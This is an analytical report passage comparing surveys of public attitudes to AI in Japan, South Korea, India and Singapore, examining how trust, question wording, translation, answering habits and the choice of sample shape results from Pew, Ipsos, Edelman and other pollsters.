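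Pew and Ipsos both surveyed South Koreans during a political crisis. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, and the Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April 2025, the day Ipsos finished interviewing. Edelman found that general trust in the South Korean government rose by 12 points between its surveys of late 2024 and late 2025, with a presidential election in between. If trust in AI regulation follows general trust, it has probably risen since the Pew and Ipsos surveys, even if AI policy has not changed.

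### Trust in companies

Across the 30 countries in Ipsos' 2025 survey, 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, and 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. Ipsos has asked the question about companies every year since 2023.

| Country | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Trust foreign companies in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 64% | 60% | 66% | 74% | 74% |
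| Singapore | 54% | 56% | 64% | 52% | 52% |
| South Korea | 40% | 37% | 39% | 36% | 36% |
| Japan | 32% | 27% | 31% | 30% | 29% |

Singapore's share fell 12 points in the last year, about twice what chance could easily produce with 500 respondents in each survey. But the fall mostly reversed an unusual rise the year before, leaving the 2026 share close to those of 2023 and 2024. India's rise to 74% coincided with suspiciously large jumps in other answers from the same sample. The shares in Japan and South Korea have barely changed.

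The last column, again from Edelman, gives average trust in companies based in a list of foreign countries, from the United States and China to Vietnam. This question did not mention AI either. The averages almost exactly match Ipsos' 2026 figures in all four countries. Some of that is luck, because only about 300 to 375 people in each country answered Edelman's question and the two surveys used different scales. But the match suggests that people may be thinking of foreign firms when they judge companies that use AI, and may trust them about as much as they trust foreign firms in general.

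Trust in domestic companies was much higher, at 89% in India, 80% in Singapore, 64% in South Korea and 58% in Japan. This may be because the best-known chatbots come from foreign companies, and people may feel differently about giving those companies their data.

The question on personal data is narrow, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean people are hostile to companies that use AI. In 2025, Ipsos asked whether people would trust companies more or less for using AI to enhance product pictures. In Japan, 59% said it would make no difference, the highest share in any country surveyed, and only 16% said they would trust such companies less.

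Edelman also polled people about AI itself in October 2025 for *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), but only in Brazil, China, Germany, Britain and the United States.

### Does trust in regulators lower worry?

If trust in regulators keeps people calm about AI, people in countries with more trust should worry less. Ipsos suggested in 2025 that low trust in the American government could explain some of the nervousness about AI in the United States, and a year later it called trust in regulation "one component" of the explanation.

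In Singapore and Japan, higher trust in government did not go with less nervousness about AI. Singaporeans trusted their government to regulate AI the most, at 81%, but 58% of them were nervous about AI products. Japanese respondents had some of the lowest trust but were the least nervous of all, at 29%. The Singaporean figures overlap by at least 39% of respondents, so at least two-thirds of the nervous respondents there trusted the government to regulate AI.

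The table gives correlations across all the countries, calculated from the published national percentages. A correlation runs from −1, when one share always falls in step as the other rises, to 1, when they rise in step. A value near 0 means neither share helps to predict the other. With this few countries, chance alone could easily produce values between about −0.4 and 0.4.

| Shares compared | Number of countries | Correlation |
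|---|---|---|
| Trust government to regulate AI, and nervous about AI products (Ipsos, 2025) | 30 | 0.04 |
| Trust government to regulate AI, and excited about AI products (Ipsos, 2025) | 30 | 0.71 |
| Trust own country to regulate AI, and more concerned than excited (Pew, 2025) | 25 | −0.51 |
| Trust government in general (Edelman), and trust it to regulate AI (Ipsos) | 23 | 0.60 |
| Trust government in general (Edelman), and nervous about AI products (Ipsos) | 23 | 0.26 |

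Across countries, trust in regulators was positively correlated with excitement about AI but had almost no correlation with nervousness. Even without Japan, the most unusual country, the correlation with nervousness is only about −0.15.

Pew's data seem to better support the idea that trust lowers worry, since countries with more trust had fewer people who were mainly concerned. But Pew's balance question doesn't measure concern and excitement separately. If trust goes with excitement, a nervous person in a high-trust country is more likely to be excited too, and so to answer "equally concerned and excited". The share of mainly concerned people would then be lower there even if people were just as nervous.

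In the Ipsos surveys, trust in companies and excitement about AI also moved together over time in Singapore and India, while nervousness barely changed. Between 2025 and 2026, Singaporeans' trust in companies fell by 12 points and their excitement by six, while nervousness stayed at 58%. In India, trust in companies and excitement both rose, though the Indian sample may have changed.

These comparisons are between countries, and the pattern could differ among individuals. Within Japan, for example, people who trust the government might well be less nervous about AI than those who don't. Some people also tend to agree with any statement, so they would say both that they trust the government and that AI makes them nervous, which could hide a real calming effect of trust. At most, the comparisons show that differences in trust do not explain why some countries are more nervous than others.

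### Does everything follow general trust?

A different explanation is that answers about both AI regulation and AI's dangers reflect how much people trust institutions in general. General trust in government did predict trust in its regulation of AI fairly well, with a correlation of 0.60, but it did not predict nervousness about AI.

Even the stronger relationship, a correlation of 0.60, accounts for only about a third of the variation between countries. The clearest exception is Colombia, where only 34% of people trusted their government in general but 66% trusted it to regulate AI. The four Asian countries fit this pattern more closely than Latin America does.

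People's trust in institutions appears to be linked to their attitudes to AI. Worldwide, Edelman (2025) found that 29% of people with a strong sense of grievance against government, business and the wealthy were comfortable with companies using AI, compared with 50% of those with little grievance. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that optimism about governments' use of AI follows trust in public institutions more closely among individuals than across countries, so a country's level of trust may not explain its overall attitude to AI. Many people also gave neutral or "do not know" answers, which the OECD suggests is because they lack the information or experience to form a judgement.

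General trust therefore seems to be a good explanation of what people say about regulators, but it does little to explain how worried they are about AI. Trust in the authorities can't account for Japan's low nervousness, because few people there have that trust. High trust, as in Singapore, doesn't seem to have removed the worry.

Trust would also be weak evidence that these publics discount extinction risk. People who are calm because they expect their government to control a danger may still think it is serious. Unlike people who think the danger is imaginary, they would have good reason to worry if they stopped trusting the government.

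### Demand for rules

People can trust a regulator and still want more regulation. In the KPMG study, 70% of respondents worldwide said that AI regulation was necessary, and 43% said that their country's existing laws and safeguards were sufficient. These shares add up to 113%, so at least 13% of respondents held both views. The 70% therefore doesn't measure demand for new rules, because some of those respondents were satisfied with existing ones.

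Gillespie and colleagues report that a clear majority in every country surveyed, including these four, supported international law and regulation of AI. Respondents also tended to prefer regulation by national governments, or by governments together with industry, to self-regulation by companies. People in emerging economies such as India were more likely than those in advanced economies to think existing safeguards were adequate.

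The most direct comparison of demand for regulation in the four countries is a 2025 Ipsos question on whether products and services that use AI should have to disclose it.

| Country | Should have to disclose | Should not | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 85% | 13% | 2% |
| Singapore | 83% | 14% | 4% |
| India | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| Japan | 66% | 21% | 14% |

India and Japan had the lowest support of the 30 countries for companies disclosing their use of AI, although their levels of trust in government differed widely. Among people with an opinion, about three-quarters in both countries wanted disclosure, compared with around 86% in Singapore and South Korea. In Singapore, at least 64% of respondents must have both trusted the government to regulate AI and wanted disclosure, so trust there did not make people think that rules were unnecessary.

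Ipsos' *Trust and transparency emerge key cornerstones of AI usage among Indians* (2025) quotes the head of Ipsos India, Amit Adarkar, as saying that "strict regulations from the government will need to be the order of the day". The survey figures he was introducing show that respondents trusted the government and wanted companies to disclose their use of AI, but they don't show that respondents wanted strict rules.

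Singaporeans' worries about AI may help explain their support for disclosure. In a separate survey by the consultancy EY (2026), 71% of respondents in Singapore worried that organisations would fail to hold themselves accountable for harmful uses of AI, compared with 59% worldwide. In Singapore, 70% also worried that organisations would fail to protect their data, and 79% feared they would no longer be able to tell what was real from what AI had generated.

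All of this demand concerns ordinary harms. Laws requiring banks to disclose their chatbots or websites to label fake videos would do little to stop a laboratory from building a system it could not control. In the KPMG study, 87% of respondents worldwide wanted laws against AI-generated misinformation, but the published findings on regulation include no figure for rules against catastrophic risk. The 85% of Koreans who support disclosure could include both people who want such rules and people who have never thought about them.

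## How question wording and answering habits change the result in Japan and South Korea

In Japan, Ipsos found more excitement than worry about AI, while Pew found the reverse. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 47% of Japanese respondents were excited about AI products and 31% were nervous. In Pew's 2025 telephone survey, 28% were mainly concerned about AI and 16% were mainly excited. Both organisations found more excitement than worry in South Korea, but the gap was 34 points in the Ipsos survey and 6 in Pew's.

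Japan and South Korea are good places to study how much the questions affect the results. Differences in who answered should matter less there because Ipsos considers its samples in both countries representative of adults under 75, which it does not claim for India or Singapore.

### Two surveys in the same spring

The gap can't be due to a change in opinion between 2025 and 2026, because it appears within a single season. Ipsos interviewed people from 21 March to 4 April 2025, while Poushter and colleagues were still collecting Pew's answers. The table compares the two surveys. The lead is the share who were excited minus the share who were nervous (Ipsos) or mainly concerned (Pew).

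| Country | Excited (Ipsos) | Nervous (Ipsos) | Lead (Ipsos) | Mainly excited (Pew) | Mainly concerned (Pew) | Lead (Pew) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 46% | 29% | +17 | 16% | 28% | −12 |
| South Korea | 69% | 40% | +29 | 22% | 16% | +6 |

Pew's lead is 29 points lower than Ipsos' in Japan and 23 points lower in South Korea. Across the 15 countries that Pew surveyed and where Ipsos calls its sample representative, Pew's lead is lower in every one except Sweden, by 14 points on average. The gap is therefore common, but it is wider than usual in Japan and South Korea.

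### What the answer format explains

The question format is the most obvious explanation for the difference. Pew lets people with mixed feelings answer "equally", so its shares are bound to be smaller than those from Ipsos' separate statements.

But people with mixed feelings don't change the lead if they all answer that way. Let $e$ be the percentage who are excited in the Ipsos survey, $n$ the percentage who are nervous and $b$ the percentage who are both. Suppose that people with only one of the feelings chose that side in Pew's survey, and that everyone else said "equally". Pew's lead would then be

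$$(e-b)-(n-b)=e-n,$$

which is exactly Ipsos' lead. In Japan, 55% said "equally", and under this rule that happens when $b$ is 15%. Pew should then have found 31% mainly excited and 14% mainly concerned. The actual figures were 16% and 28%, nearly the reverse.

The rule fails if people with mixed feelings lean towards concern. If every nervous person in Japan was also excited, but more weakly, they would all have told Pew that they were mainly concerned. The predicted result would be 17% mainly excited, 29% mainly concerned and 54% "equally", which is almost exactly what Pew found. It is unlikely that every nervous person was also excited, but the example shows that the surveys can be reconciled without a large change of mind. It also suggests that many of the Japanese who said "equally" had no strong feeling of either kind, because in the example none of them had agreed with either Ipsos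 statement.

Strength of feeling probably explains part of the result, because Pew's question makes mildly excited people weigh their excitement against their worries.

Japanese answers can be favourable even when a question asks people to weigh benefits against drawbacks. In 2025, 48% of Japanese respondents agreed with Ipsos' statement that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and 32% disagreed. In South Korea, 67% agreed and 24% disagreed. But the statement was worded in favour of AI, so people who tend to agree with any statement would have raised the favourable share.

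### Other differences between the surveys

People may be much more willing to call themselves "concerned" than "nervous". A teacher can be concerned about pupils cheating with a chatbot without feeling nervous about it. Pew Research Center found that 83% of Japanese adults were either more concerned than excited about AI or equally concerned and excited, whereas only 29% told Ipsos they were nervous. The KPMG study also found a high level of worry in Japan, which fits this explanation.

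The questions also differed in subject. People can choose which AI products they buy, but the "increased use" of AI "in daily life" also includes an employer screening job applications with AI or a bank replacing its telephone staff with it.

Pew surveyed people by telephone, while Ipsos' respondents read the questions on a screen. In Japan, 14% of Ipsos' respondents gave no opinion on excitement and 17% gave none on nervousness, but only 1% of Pew's gave no answer. Some of the people who answered "equally" to Pew probably had no opinion.

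Ipsos leaves out Japanese people over 74, but this makes only a small difference. If they were as concerned as Pew's respondents aged 50 and over, removing them from Pew's sample would lower the mainly concerned share from 28% to about 26%.

A pollster could measure the effect of the wording by giving a random half of a Japanese sample Pew's question and the other half Ipsos' statements. Nobody appears to have published such a test for AI, so any estimate of how much each cause contributes to the gap is a guess.

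### Midpoint answering

People in different countries may also use the same answer scale differently, whatever they think about AI. Many researchers believe that East Asians tend to choose the middle or least committed option, a habit called midpoint answering. If that's right, it could inflate the share of people in Japan and South Korea who answered "equally" to Pew.

*Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) is the best-known test of these answering habits. It gave the same questionnaire to 944 high school students in the Japanese city of Sendai, 1,357 in Taipei, 687 in two Canadian cities and 2,174 in two American areas. The students rated 57 items about school, their abilities and their values on seven-point scales. Japanese students chose the midpoint on an average of 17.0 items (30%), compared with 15.0 in Taiwan, 12.7 in Canada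 and 11.7 (about 21%) in the United States. American students chose the two ends of the scale most often.

Chen and colleagues call these differences small, which is fair for the sample as a whole, since a student's country accounts for only about 10% of the variation in midpoint use. But the gap between Japan and the United States is almost 0.9 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call large.

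The habit of choosing middle answers also depends on the answers available. *Response Categories and Potential Cultural Bias* (1998) reports that managers from China, Japan and Hong Kong gave answers that clustered more in the middle than those of managers from the United States, Germany and Britain. The clustering decreased on scales with an even number of answers, which have no midpoint. Pew's question has an explicit middle answer, while the published results for Ipsos' statements have none, so the habit should affect Pew's figures more.

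*中间偏好* ("Middle preference"), a much larger study by 句 and 陈, complicates this. It combined seven rounds of the World Values Survey from 1981 to 2022, covering more than 430,000 people in 106 countries and regions, to measure how likely people were to avoid the ends of a scale. Confucian East Asia ranked highest, ahead of the English-speaking countries and Europe, and South Asia ranked lower still. This was mainly because East Asians gave moderate answers, such as "agree" instead of "strongly agree", rather than choosing the exact midpoint. On family ethics and questions of right and wrong, however, they were more likely to give extreme answers.

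A habit of choosing moderate answers has little effect on Ipsos' figures, because Ipsos adds mild and strong agreement together. Pew's "equally" is an exact midpoint, and 句 and 陈 found most of the East Asian difference elsewhere on the scale. They also found that the habit varies with the subject, so Chen and colleagues' findings on questions about school may not apply to AI.

There is little evidence for South Korea. Neither the students nor the managers were Korean, and Che and Lee note in *Examining Midpoint Response Style among Korean Americans* that researchers have often assumed that Koreans, Chinese and Japanese favour midpoint answers, but few have shown it. Applying the Japanese result to South Korea would be risky, because answering habits may differ between East Asian countries. *Lost in translation?*, an article in the market research trade magazine Research Live, describes a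 comparison that found the usual pattern in Japan but significant differences between Japan and China.

Ipsos' 2025 survey offers a rough test of answering habits in both countries. It asked whether AI would make seven things better, make them worse or leave them the same: the respondent's job, health, entertainment and speed at getting things done, as well as the job market, the economy and the amount of disinformation online. Japan had the highest "stay the same" share of all 30 countries on six of the seven. The average share across the seven was 44% in Japan, 36% in South Korea and 31% in all the countries together.

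The Japanese figure fits a habit of choosing the midpoint, but people in Japan may also really expect AI to change little. South Koreans were only 5 points above the average on this question. On Pew's question, they were more likely to choose the middle answer than people in any other country surveyed, 19 points above the median country. A general preference for middle answers therefore seems a poor explanation of South Korea's 61%, and many South Koreans probably do have mixed feelings about AI.

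### Acquiescence

Acquiescence is a problem for Ipsos because all its statements invite agreement. Suppose that a share $a$ of people agree with everything and the rest answer truthfully. The published lead for excitement is then

$$\big[e+a(1-e)\big]-\big[n+a(1-n)\big]=(1-a)(e-n),$$

where $e$ and $n$ are now the true shares. Acquiescence makes the lead smaller but can't reverse it. If 10% of Japanese respondents agreed with everything, the published lead of 17 points would have been 19 without them. So acquiescence doesn't explain why Ipsos found more excitement than nervousness in Japan.

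Answering habits can, however, distort comparisons between countries on a single feeling. Japanese respondents agreed less than the 30-country average with all ten of the statements below.

| Statement (Ipsos, 2025) | Japan | South Korea | 30-country average |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have a good understanding of what AI is | 41% | 70% | 67% |
| I know which products use AI | 38% | 63% | 52% |
| AI products make me nervous | 29% | 40% | 53% |
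| AI products make me excited | 46% | 69% | 52% |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48% | 67% | 56% |
| I trust companies that use AI with my data | 31% | 39% | 48% |
| I trust AI not to discriminate | 39% | 52% | 54% |
| I trust people not to discriminate | 30% | 33% | 45% |
| Companies should have to disclose their use of AI | 66% | 85% | 79% |
| I trust my government to regulate AI | 32% | 46% | 54% |
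| Average of the ten | 40% | 56% | 56% |

Some of the statements are favourable to AI, some are unfavourable and one isn't about AI. A public that was simply calm about AI would agree less that AI makes it nervous, but it would have no reason to agree less that companies should disclose their use of AI. The Japanese seem reluctant to agree with statements, to hold opinions on the subject, or both. South Koreans show no sign of this.

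### Do the habits change comparisons between countries?

Chen and colleagues tested whether answering habits had created the differences between countries. They first merged the three answers at each end of the scale, so that strong and mild answers counted the same, and then also dropped the midpoint answers. If the habits were responsible, the differences should have shrunk.

The differences between countries hardly changed. Eta-squared, the share of the variation in answers that lies between countries rather than within them, averaged 0.20 across the items in the original data, 0.22 after the first step and 0.20 after the second. The number of items on which Japanese and American students differed significantly went from 47 to 46 and back to 47.

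This is the strongest evidence that answering habits matter little, but most of the differences between the East Asian and North American students were large, at a third to half of a standard deviation. Canadians and Americans were much closer, and the number of items on which they differed fell from 27 to 16 after the correction. Habits can therefore create or hide small differences between countries, including in polls on AI, even if they rarely overturn large ones.

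The same correction can be applied to Pew's figures by leaving out everyone who said "equally" or gave no answer. Among the rest, 58% were mainly excited in South Korea, 36% in Japan and 17% in the United States. The three countries are in the same order as for the lead in the full results. But the correction discards 56% of the Japanese respondents and 62% of the Koreans, and assumes that their answers were only a habit, when many of them may have meant what they said.

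Midpoint answering can't account for the whole disagreement between Pew and Ipsos either. Japanese students chose the midpoint about 9 percentage points more often than American students. If the same excess were present in Pew's survey and all of those people were really excited, Japan would still have fewer people mainly excited (25%) than mainly concerned (28%). The habit might be stronger with three answers than with seven, but to explain Ipsos' 17-point lead for excitement, it would have to be much stronger and affect only excited people.

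### Translation

Respondents read or heard the questions in translation. Ipsos' *「AI にワクワクする」を感じている日本人 51％* (2023), a press release from its Japanese office, quotes the excitement statement as ワクワクさせられる, roughly "makes me feel *wakuwaku*". *Wakuwaku* is a light, cheerful word for the feeling of looking forward to something, such as a holiday. English "excited" is close, but can also describe agitation.

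Ipsos translates "nervous" as 不安 (*fuan*), as in the 2026 results in PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026). *Fuan* means unease or anxiety about what might happen, and covers worries about pensions or earthquakes as well as nerves before an exam. It is arguably closer to Pew's "concerned" than "nervous" is. Respondents should find it easier to agree with than "nervous", so the translation probably doesn't explain why Japan had the lowest nervousness of the 30 countries. Nobody seems to have tested this on Japanese respondents.

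Ipsos has translated its findings less consistently than its questions:

- Ipsos' *A.I.に対する世界の見方 2023* (2023), the Japanese edition of that year's report, has a heading about mixed feelings and rising 緊張感 (*kinchōkan*), a feeling of tension.
- Ipsos (2024), in its Japanese summary, translated "excited" as ワクワク and, in the next sentence, "excitement" as 興奮 (*kōfun*), which can also mean agitation. The Ipsos original in English uses forms of the same word both times.
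- Ipsos (2025) used 期待 (*kitai*), which means expectation or hope. A person can have high expectations of a new hospital scanner without being thrilled by it.

Journalists working from the 2025 summary could fairly report in Japanese that half the world has hopes for AI, and in English that half the world is excited about it. The questionnaire probably stayed the same, since the 2023 and 2026 releases both use ワクワク (*wakuwaku*, "excited"). The excited share in Japan was also fairly steady, at 51%, 47%, 46% and 47% from 2023 to 2026, and a switch to *kitai* ("hope") would probably have caused a jump.

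The tone of *wakuwaku* may also help explain why so many Japanese respondents agree with the statement that uses it while expecting little from AI. In 2023 only 19% expected AI to improve their own job, the lowest share of 31 countries. Ipsos' Japanese office concluded that people were hopeful about AI but did not yet have a concrete idea of what it would do for them.

Neither company seems to have published its Korean wording, and Pew's topline gives its questions only in English. Someone translating "excitement" into Korean would face a similar choice, for example between 기대 (*gidae*, expectation) and 설렘 (*seollem*, a flutter of anticipation). If Ipsos chose the milder word, South Korea's 69% would be less striking than it looks in English, but that is speculation.

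### Corrections, and the comparisons that hold up

Besides merging answers and dropping midpoints, researchers often subtract each person's average answer across many questions, which shows how much more or less that person agreed with one statement than with the others. Ipsos publishes only national percentages, but its table of ten statements allows a rough version of this calculation. Agreement with the statement about nervousness is 11 percentage points below the average for the ten statements in Japan, 16 points below in South Korea and 3 points below across the 30 countries.

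In the raw figures, the Japanese look less nervous than South Koreans (29% against 40%). After this correction, they look slightly more nervous. That matches Pew's finding that more Japanese than South Koreans were mainly concerned (28% against 16%). But among people who gave an opinion, the Japanese are still less nervous than South Koreans.

The subtraction also removes real differences. Fewer people in Japan say they understand AI, and their understanding may well be lower. Treating this as an answering habit would make Japan look more nervous than it is. Better corrections would need new questions. In one method, respondents first rate how nervous invented people are, such as a man who has stopped using his bank because it uses AI, and researchers then use those ratings to work out what each respondent means by "nervous".

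It isn't safe, then, to say whether the Japanese or South Koreans are more worried. The difference in excitement is clearer, because South Koreans were more excited than the Japanese in both surveys and after every correction. Both publics remain much less worried than Americans, of whom 50% were mainly concerned in Pew's survey and 64% were nervous in Ipsos's.

The Ipsos and Pew surveys only partly agree on how countries rank. For the 15 countries with representative Ipsos samples, the correlation between the two leads is 0.62. South Korea ranks first in both surveys, and Japan ranks second in Ipsos' and ties for third in Pew's. But Italy ranks fourth in Ipsos' and second from last in Pew's, so a country's rank in a single survey can mean little.

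Changes within a country over time are the safest to interpret. If Japanese respondents are reluctant to agree with statements, they were presumably just as reluctant each year, so the habit largely cancels out in comparisons between years. The steady rise in Japanese nervousness and the jump in South Korea after ChatGPT's release are therefore more trustworthy than the levels, provided that Ipsos kept the wording and the panel the same.

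Comparisons between men and women within one country should also be fairly safe, since the study that Research Live describes found no significant difference in their answering styles. The study did find differences between age groups, but Pew's 24-point gap in concern between the oldest and youngest Japanese adults is probably too wide to be explained by answering style.

The Japan Times column about the Terminator and Astro Boy relied on a raw level of nervousness about AI. Question wording and answering habits distort this kind of figure most.

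## How the choice of sample changes the result in India and Singapore

The polls in Japan and South Korea disagree largely because their questions differed, but in India their samples were also very different. In 2026, 79% of Ipsos' Indian respondents said that AI products excite them. In Pew's national face-to-face survey a year earlier, 16% of Indians were mainly excited and 26% gave no answer. Even if everyone who answered Pew felt some excitement, including those who were mainly concerned, the share would be only 74%.

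### The household class behind the 2026 figures

For the India report from the 2026 Monitor, Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,000 people online "among NCCS A". NCCS is the New Consumer Classification System, which market researchers use to sort Indian households by what they are likely to buy. The Market Research Society of India and the Media Research Users Council (MRUC) developed it, according to afaqs!, an Indian advertising trade publication.

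The system grades households by the education of the chief wage earner and how many of 11 listed items the household has. MRUC's *New Consumer Classification System* lists an electricity connection, ceiling fan, gas stove, two-wheeler, colour television, refrigerator, washing machine, computer, car, air conditioner and agricultural land. Each household gets one of twelve grades, from A1 at the top to E3 at the bottom, which researchers usually merge into classes A to E. A graduate's family with a car and a washing machine would be near the top. According to afaqs!, a rich family that lives simply and owns only five of the items can end up in the lower part of the scale, because the system measures consumption and not wealth.

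Class A is a small part of India. In MRUC's *Indian Readership Survey 2019 Q3* (2019), which covered 329,900 households, the classes had these shares:

| Class | Share of India, 2019 |
|---|---|
| A | 16.8% |
| B | 21.5% |
| C | 28.5% |
| D and E | 33.2% |

The readership survey is a good source for this because its interviewers visit randomly chosen homes in towns and villages. Television data lead to a similar estimate. In 2020, class A made up 27% of households with a television, according to Business Insider India's *TV Owning Female population grew by 7%*, and about two-thirds of all households had one, according to BARC India's *TV Universe Estimates 2020* (2020). Class A was therefore about 18% of all households, assuming that hardly any class A household lacks a television.

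The share has probably grown since. MRUC's figure for class A rose from 15.4% to 16.8% over three successive reports in 2019. Each report averaged four rounds of interviews and replaced one round from 2017 with a new one. The average rose by 0.6 to 0.8 points each time, so each new round had roughly 2.4 to 3.2 points more class A households than the round it replaced, or a little over one point more per year. If the growth continued in a straight line, class A would be about a quarter of India by 2026. This projection is crude, and the pandemic came in between.

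The top class, A1, has also grown from 0.5% of households when the system was new, more than half of them in the six largest cities (Research Live, 2011), to 2.5% by 2019. As more families buy televisions and refrigerators, the list separates rich from poor less well, so class A in 2026 is not quite the same group as it was in 2019. Comparisons over time have to allow for this, even between polls that interviewed only class A.

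### Which Indians the headlines describe

In its India report, Ipsos calls its respondents "affluent Indian online consumers". Its press release, *71% Indians Say AI’s Societal Benefits Outweigh Environmental Costs* (2026), is less careful. The headline refers to Indians in general, and the text switches between "Indians" and "Urban Indians". The head of Ipsos India, Suresh Ramalingam, explains only at the end that the views are those of the "higher socio economic class".

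"Urban Indians" is also too broad a description of the people Ipsos interviewed, who came from grades A1, A2 and A3. In MRUC's *Indian Readership Survey Q1 2019* (2019), these grades together made up 29% of urban India, so about seven in ten urban households were outside them, not counting villages.

The two Ipsos documents also differ on what the respondents said. In the press release, 63% admit that they do not always check what AI tools produce. In the India report, 63% "fully trust AI to deliver without needing to verify the output". People can skip checking an answer without fully trusting it, so the press release's wording is safer. Support for making companies disclose their use of AI is 83% in the press release and "more than 90%" in the India report.

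### Why 65% and 79% do not make a rise

The share of excited respondents in India rose from 65% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, but the two surveys sampled different groups and used different methods. For the 2025 edition, Ipsos interviewed about 2,200 Indians, 1,800 face to face and 400 online. They came from classes A, B and C in the largest cities and in three tiers of smaller ones. Ipsos called them a "large subset" of urban India. In 2026, all respondents belonged to class A and answered online.

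At most 29% of Indian households could have taken part in the 2025 survey, based on 2019 proportions, when about 35% of households were urban and 82% of those were in classes A to C. Class A made up about 17% of all households, urban and rural.

Neither the India report nor the press release gives an earlier Indian figure for comparison. The India report appears to contain an unaddressed editor's note, "One comparative data point here will be good". Readers can see a rise only by comparing two separate reports. The table makes this comparison, using the earlier figures from the 2025 report, to show how abruptly the answers changed.

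| Share of Indian respondents | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excited about AI products | 66% | 63% | 65% | 79% |
| See more benefits than drawbacks | 65% | 62% | 67% | 80% |
| Understand what AI is | 64% | 64% | 67% | 82% |
| Know which products use AI | 62% | 62% | 65% | 81% |
| Expect AI to improve the economy | 54% | 52% | 49% | 65% |
| Nervous about AI products | 58% | 51% | 65% | 63% |

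For three years, none of the first five shares moved by more than five points from one year to the next. Then all five rose by 13 to 16 points in the year Ipsos changed the sample. Support for disclosure also rose by 16 points, from 67% to 83%, although wanting companies to disclose their use of AI does not suggest enthusiasm for it. People in class A are better educated and use more technology, so they are probably more willing to agree with any sensible-sounding statement about AI.

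A simple calculation shows how little the change of sample would need to do. Suppose that class A made up the same share of the 2025 sample as of classes A to C in urban India in 2019, which is 35%, and that 79% of class A was already excited in 2025. If $x$ is the excited share among the other respondents, then

$$0.35 \times 79 + 0.65\,x = 65, \quad\text{so}\quad x \approx 57.$$

A gap of 22 points between class A and classes B and C would therefore account for the whole rise, even if nobody changed their mind. A gap that size is plausible but unproven, and this explanation assumes that Ipsos used the same classification in both years. Some of the rise may be real. Ipsos could largely settle this by publishing the 2025 results for class A alone.

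The same caution applies to nervousness, which looks steady at 65% and 63%. It may have risen or fallen among Indians as a whole without showing in these figures, because the sample changed. The new sample did not cause the 14-point jump in nervousness that Stanford HAI highlighted, since that came a year earlier.

### Adding the people whom Ipsos did not reach

If a share $w$ of the population resembles the sample and $p_1$ of them are excited, and $p_2$ of everyone else are excited, the national figure is

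$$p = w\,p_1 + (1-w)\,p_2.$$

An online survey of class A measures only $p_1$. This example assumes that $w$ is 20%, which is between the 2019 share and the 2026 projection. With $p_1$ at 79%, the national figure could be anywhere from 16%, if nobody outside class A is excited, to 96%, if everybody outside it is.

Getting a single number requires an assumption about the other 80%. The figures in the table are invented for illustration, apart from the 79%. The table gives the other 80% a large no-opinion share because Pew found that only 46% of Indian adults said they had heard of AI.

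| Group | Share of adults | Excited | Not excited | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | 20% | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| Everyone else | 80% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| All adults | 100% | 40% | 19% | 41% |

In this hypothetical example, the choice of sample changes the result from "four in five Indians are excited about AI" to "two in five are excited, and two in five have no opinion". A newspaper could still report that 67% are excited by leaving out the people with no opinion.

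The national figure depends heavily on how many of the majority are assumed to be excited. If 10% were, it would be 24%, and if 50% were, it would be 56%. It would reach 79% only if the majority, including farm labourers in Bihar, were as excited as graduates in Mumbai who own cars and laptops.

Ipsos weights its samples to match the census, but neither weighting nor the statistical controls in the KPMG study can add the views of people missing from the sample.

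The same calculation applies to fear of AI. If an online panel of class A Indians had dismissed the idea that AI could cause extinction, that would be evidence about the views of only about a fifth of the country.

### The other Indian samples

The surveys in this report sampled India in six different ways.

| Survey | Interviews in India | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| World Risk Poll, 2021 | Telephone or face to face | Probability sample of people aged 15 and over |
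| Pew, 2025 | Face to face | National sample of adults |
| United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), 2024–25 | 1,030 by telephone | Quotas for age, gender and education |
| Ipsos, 2025 | About 1,800 face to face and 400 online | Classes A to C in cities and larger towns |
| Ipsos, 2026 | About 1,000 online | Class A |
| KPMG and University of Melbourne, 2024–25 | About 1,000 online | Panel members, 87% of them with a degree |

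The first two surveys in the table best represent the whole country, and they also found the least enthusiasm for AI. The World Risk Poll found that 31% of people in Southern Asia, most of whom live in India, expected AI to mostly help. Poushter and colleagues describe Pew's results as coming from national samples, and no other recent survey in the table has both a national sample and interviews in people's homes. Home interviews can include people who have no internet connection or telephone.

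UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) lies somewhere in the middle. It covered 21 countries, including India, Japan and South Korea but not Singapore. GeoPoll telephoned people in India between November 2024 and January 2025. Telephone polls can reach most of the country, since 93% of Indian households already had a mobile phone in MRUC's early 2019 survey. The education quota should have kept graduates from being overrepresented, as they were in the KPMG study.

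The data may be less nationally representative than UNDP claims. UNDP reports that GeoPoll dialled random numbers "in some cases" but doesn't name the countries, so the Indian respondents may have come from an existing list of contacts. One person also often carries the household's phone. If that is the husband, his wife is harder to reach, and the gender quotas fill up with women who have their own phones.

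More select samples do not always give more positive answers. In the KPMG study, 55% of Indian respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks. A few months later, 67% of Ipsos' less select sample saw more benefits than drawbacks. KPMG's respondents could choose a midpoint, and about a quarter of them took neither side. Many were also judging software that hires people or diagnoses illness. The sample explains a lot in India, but the wording also matters.

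The narrow samples don't represent Indians as a whole, but they are still useful for some purposes. Class A households probably contain most of the Indians who write software, run companies and advise ministers, and a bank planning a chatbot has good reason to care what its richer customers think.

### Singapore

Ipsos' Singapore sample has some of the same faults on a much smaller scale. The company interviews about 500 people there, aged 21 to 74, and describes them as more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. Because Singapore is a city-state, the likely bias is towards people with more education and money who are comfortable online, rather than towards city dwellers.

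Leaving people out matters less when they are few. The error from interviewing only the connected group is

$$p_1 - p = (1-w)(p_1-p_2).$$

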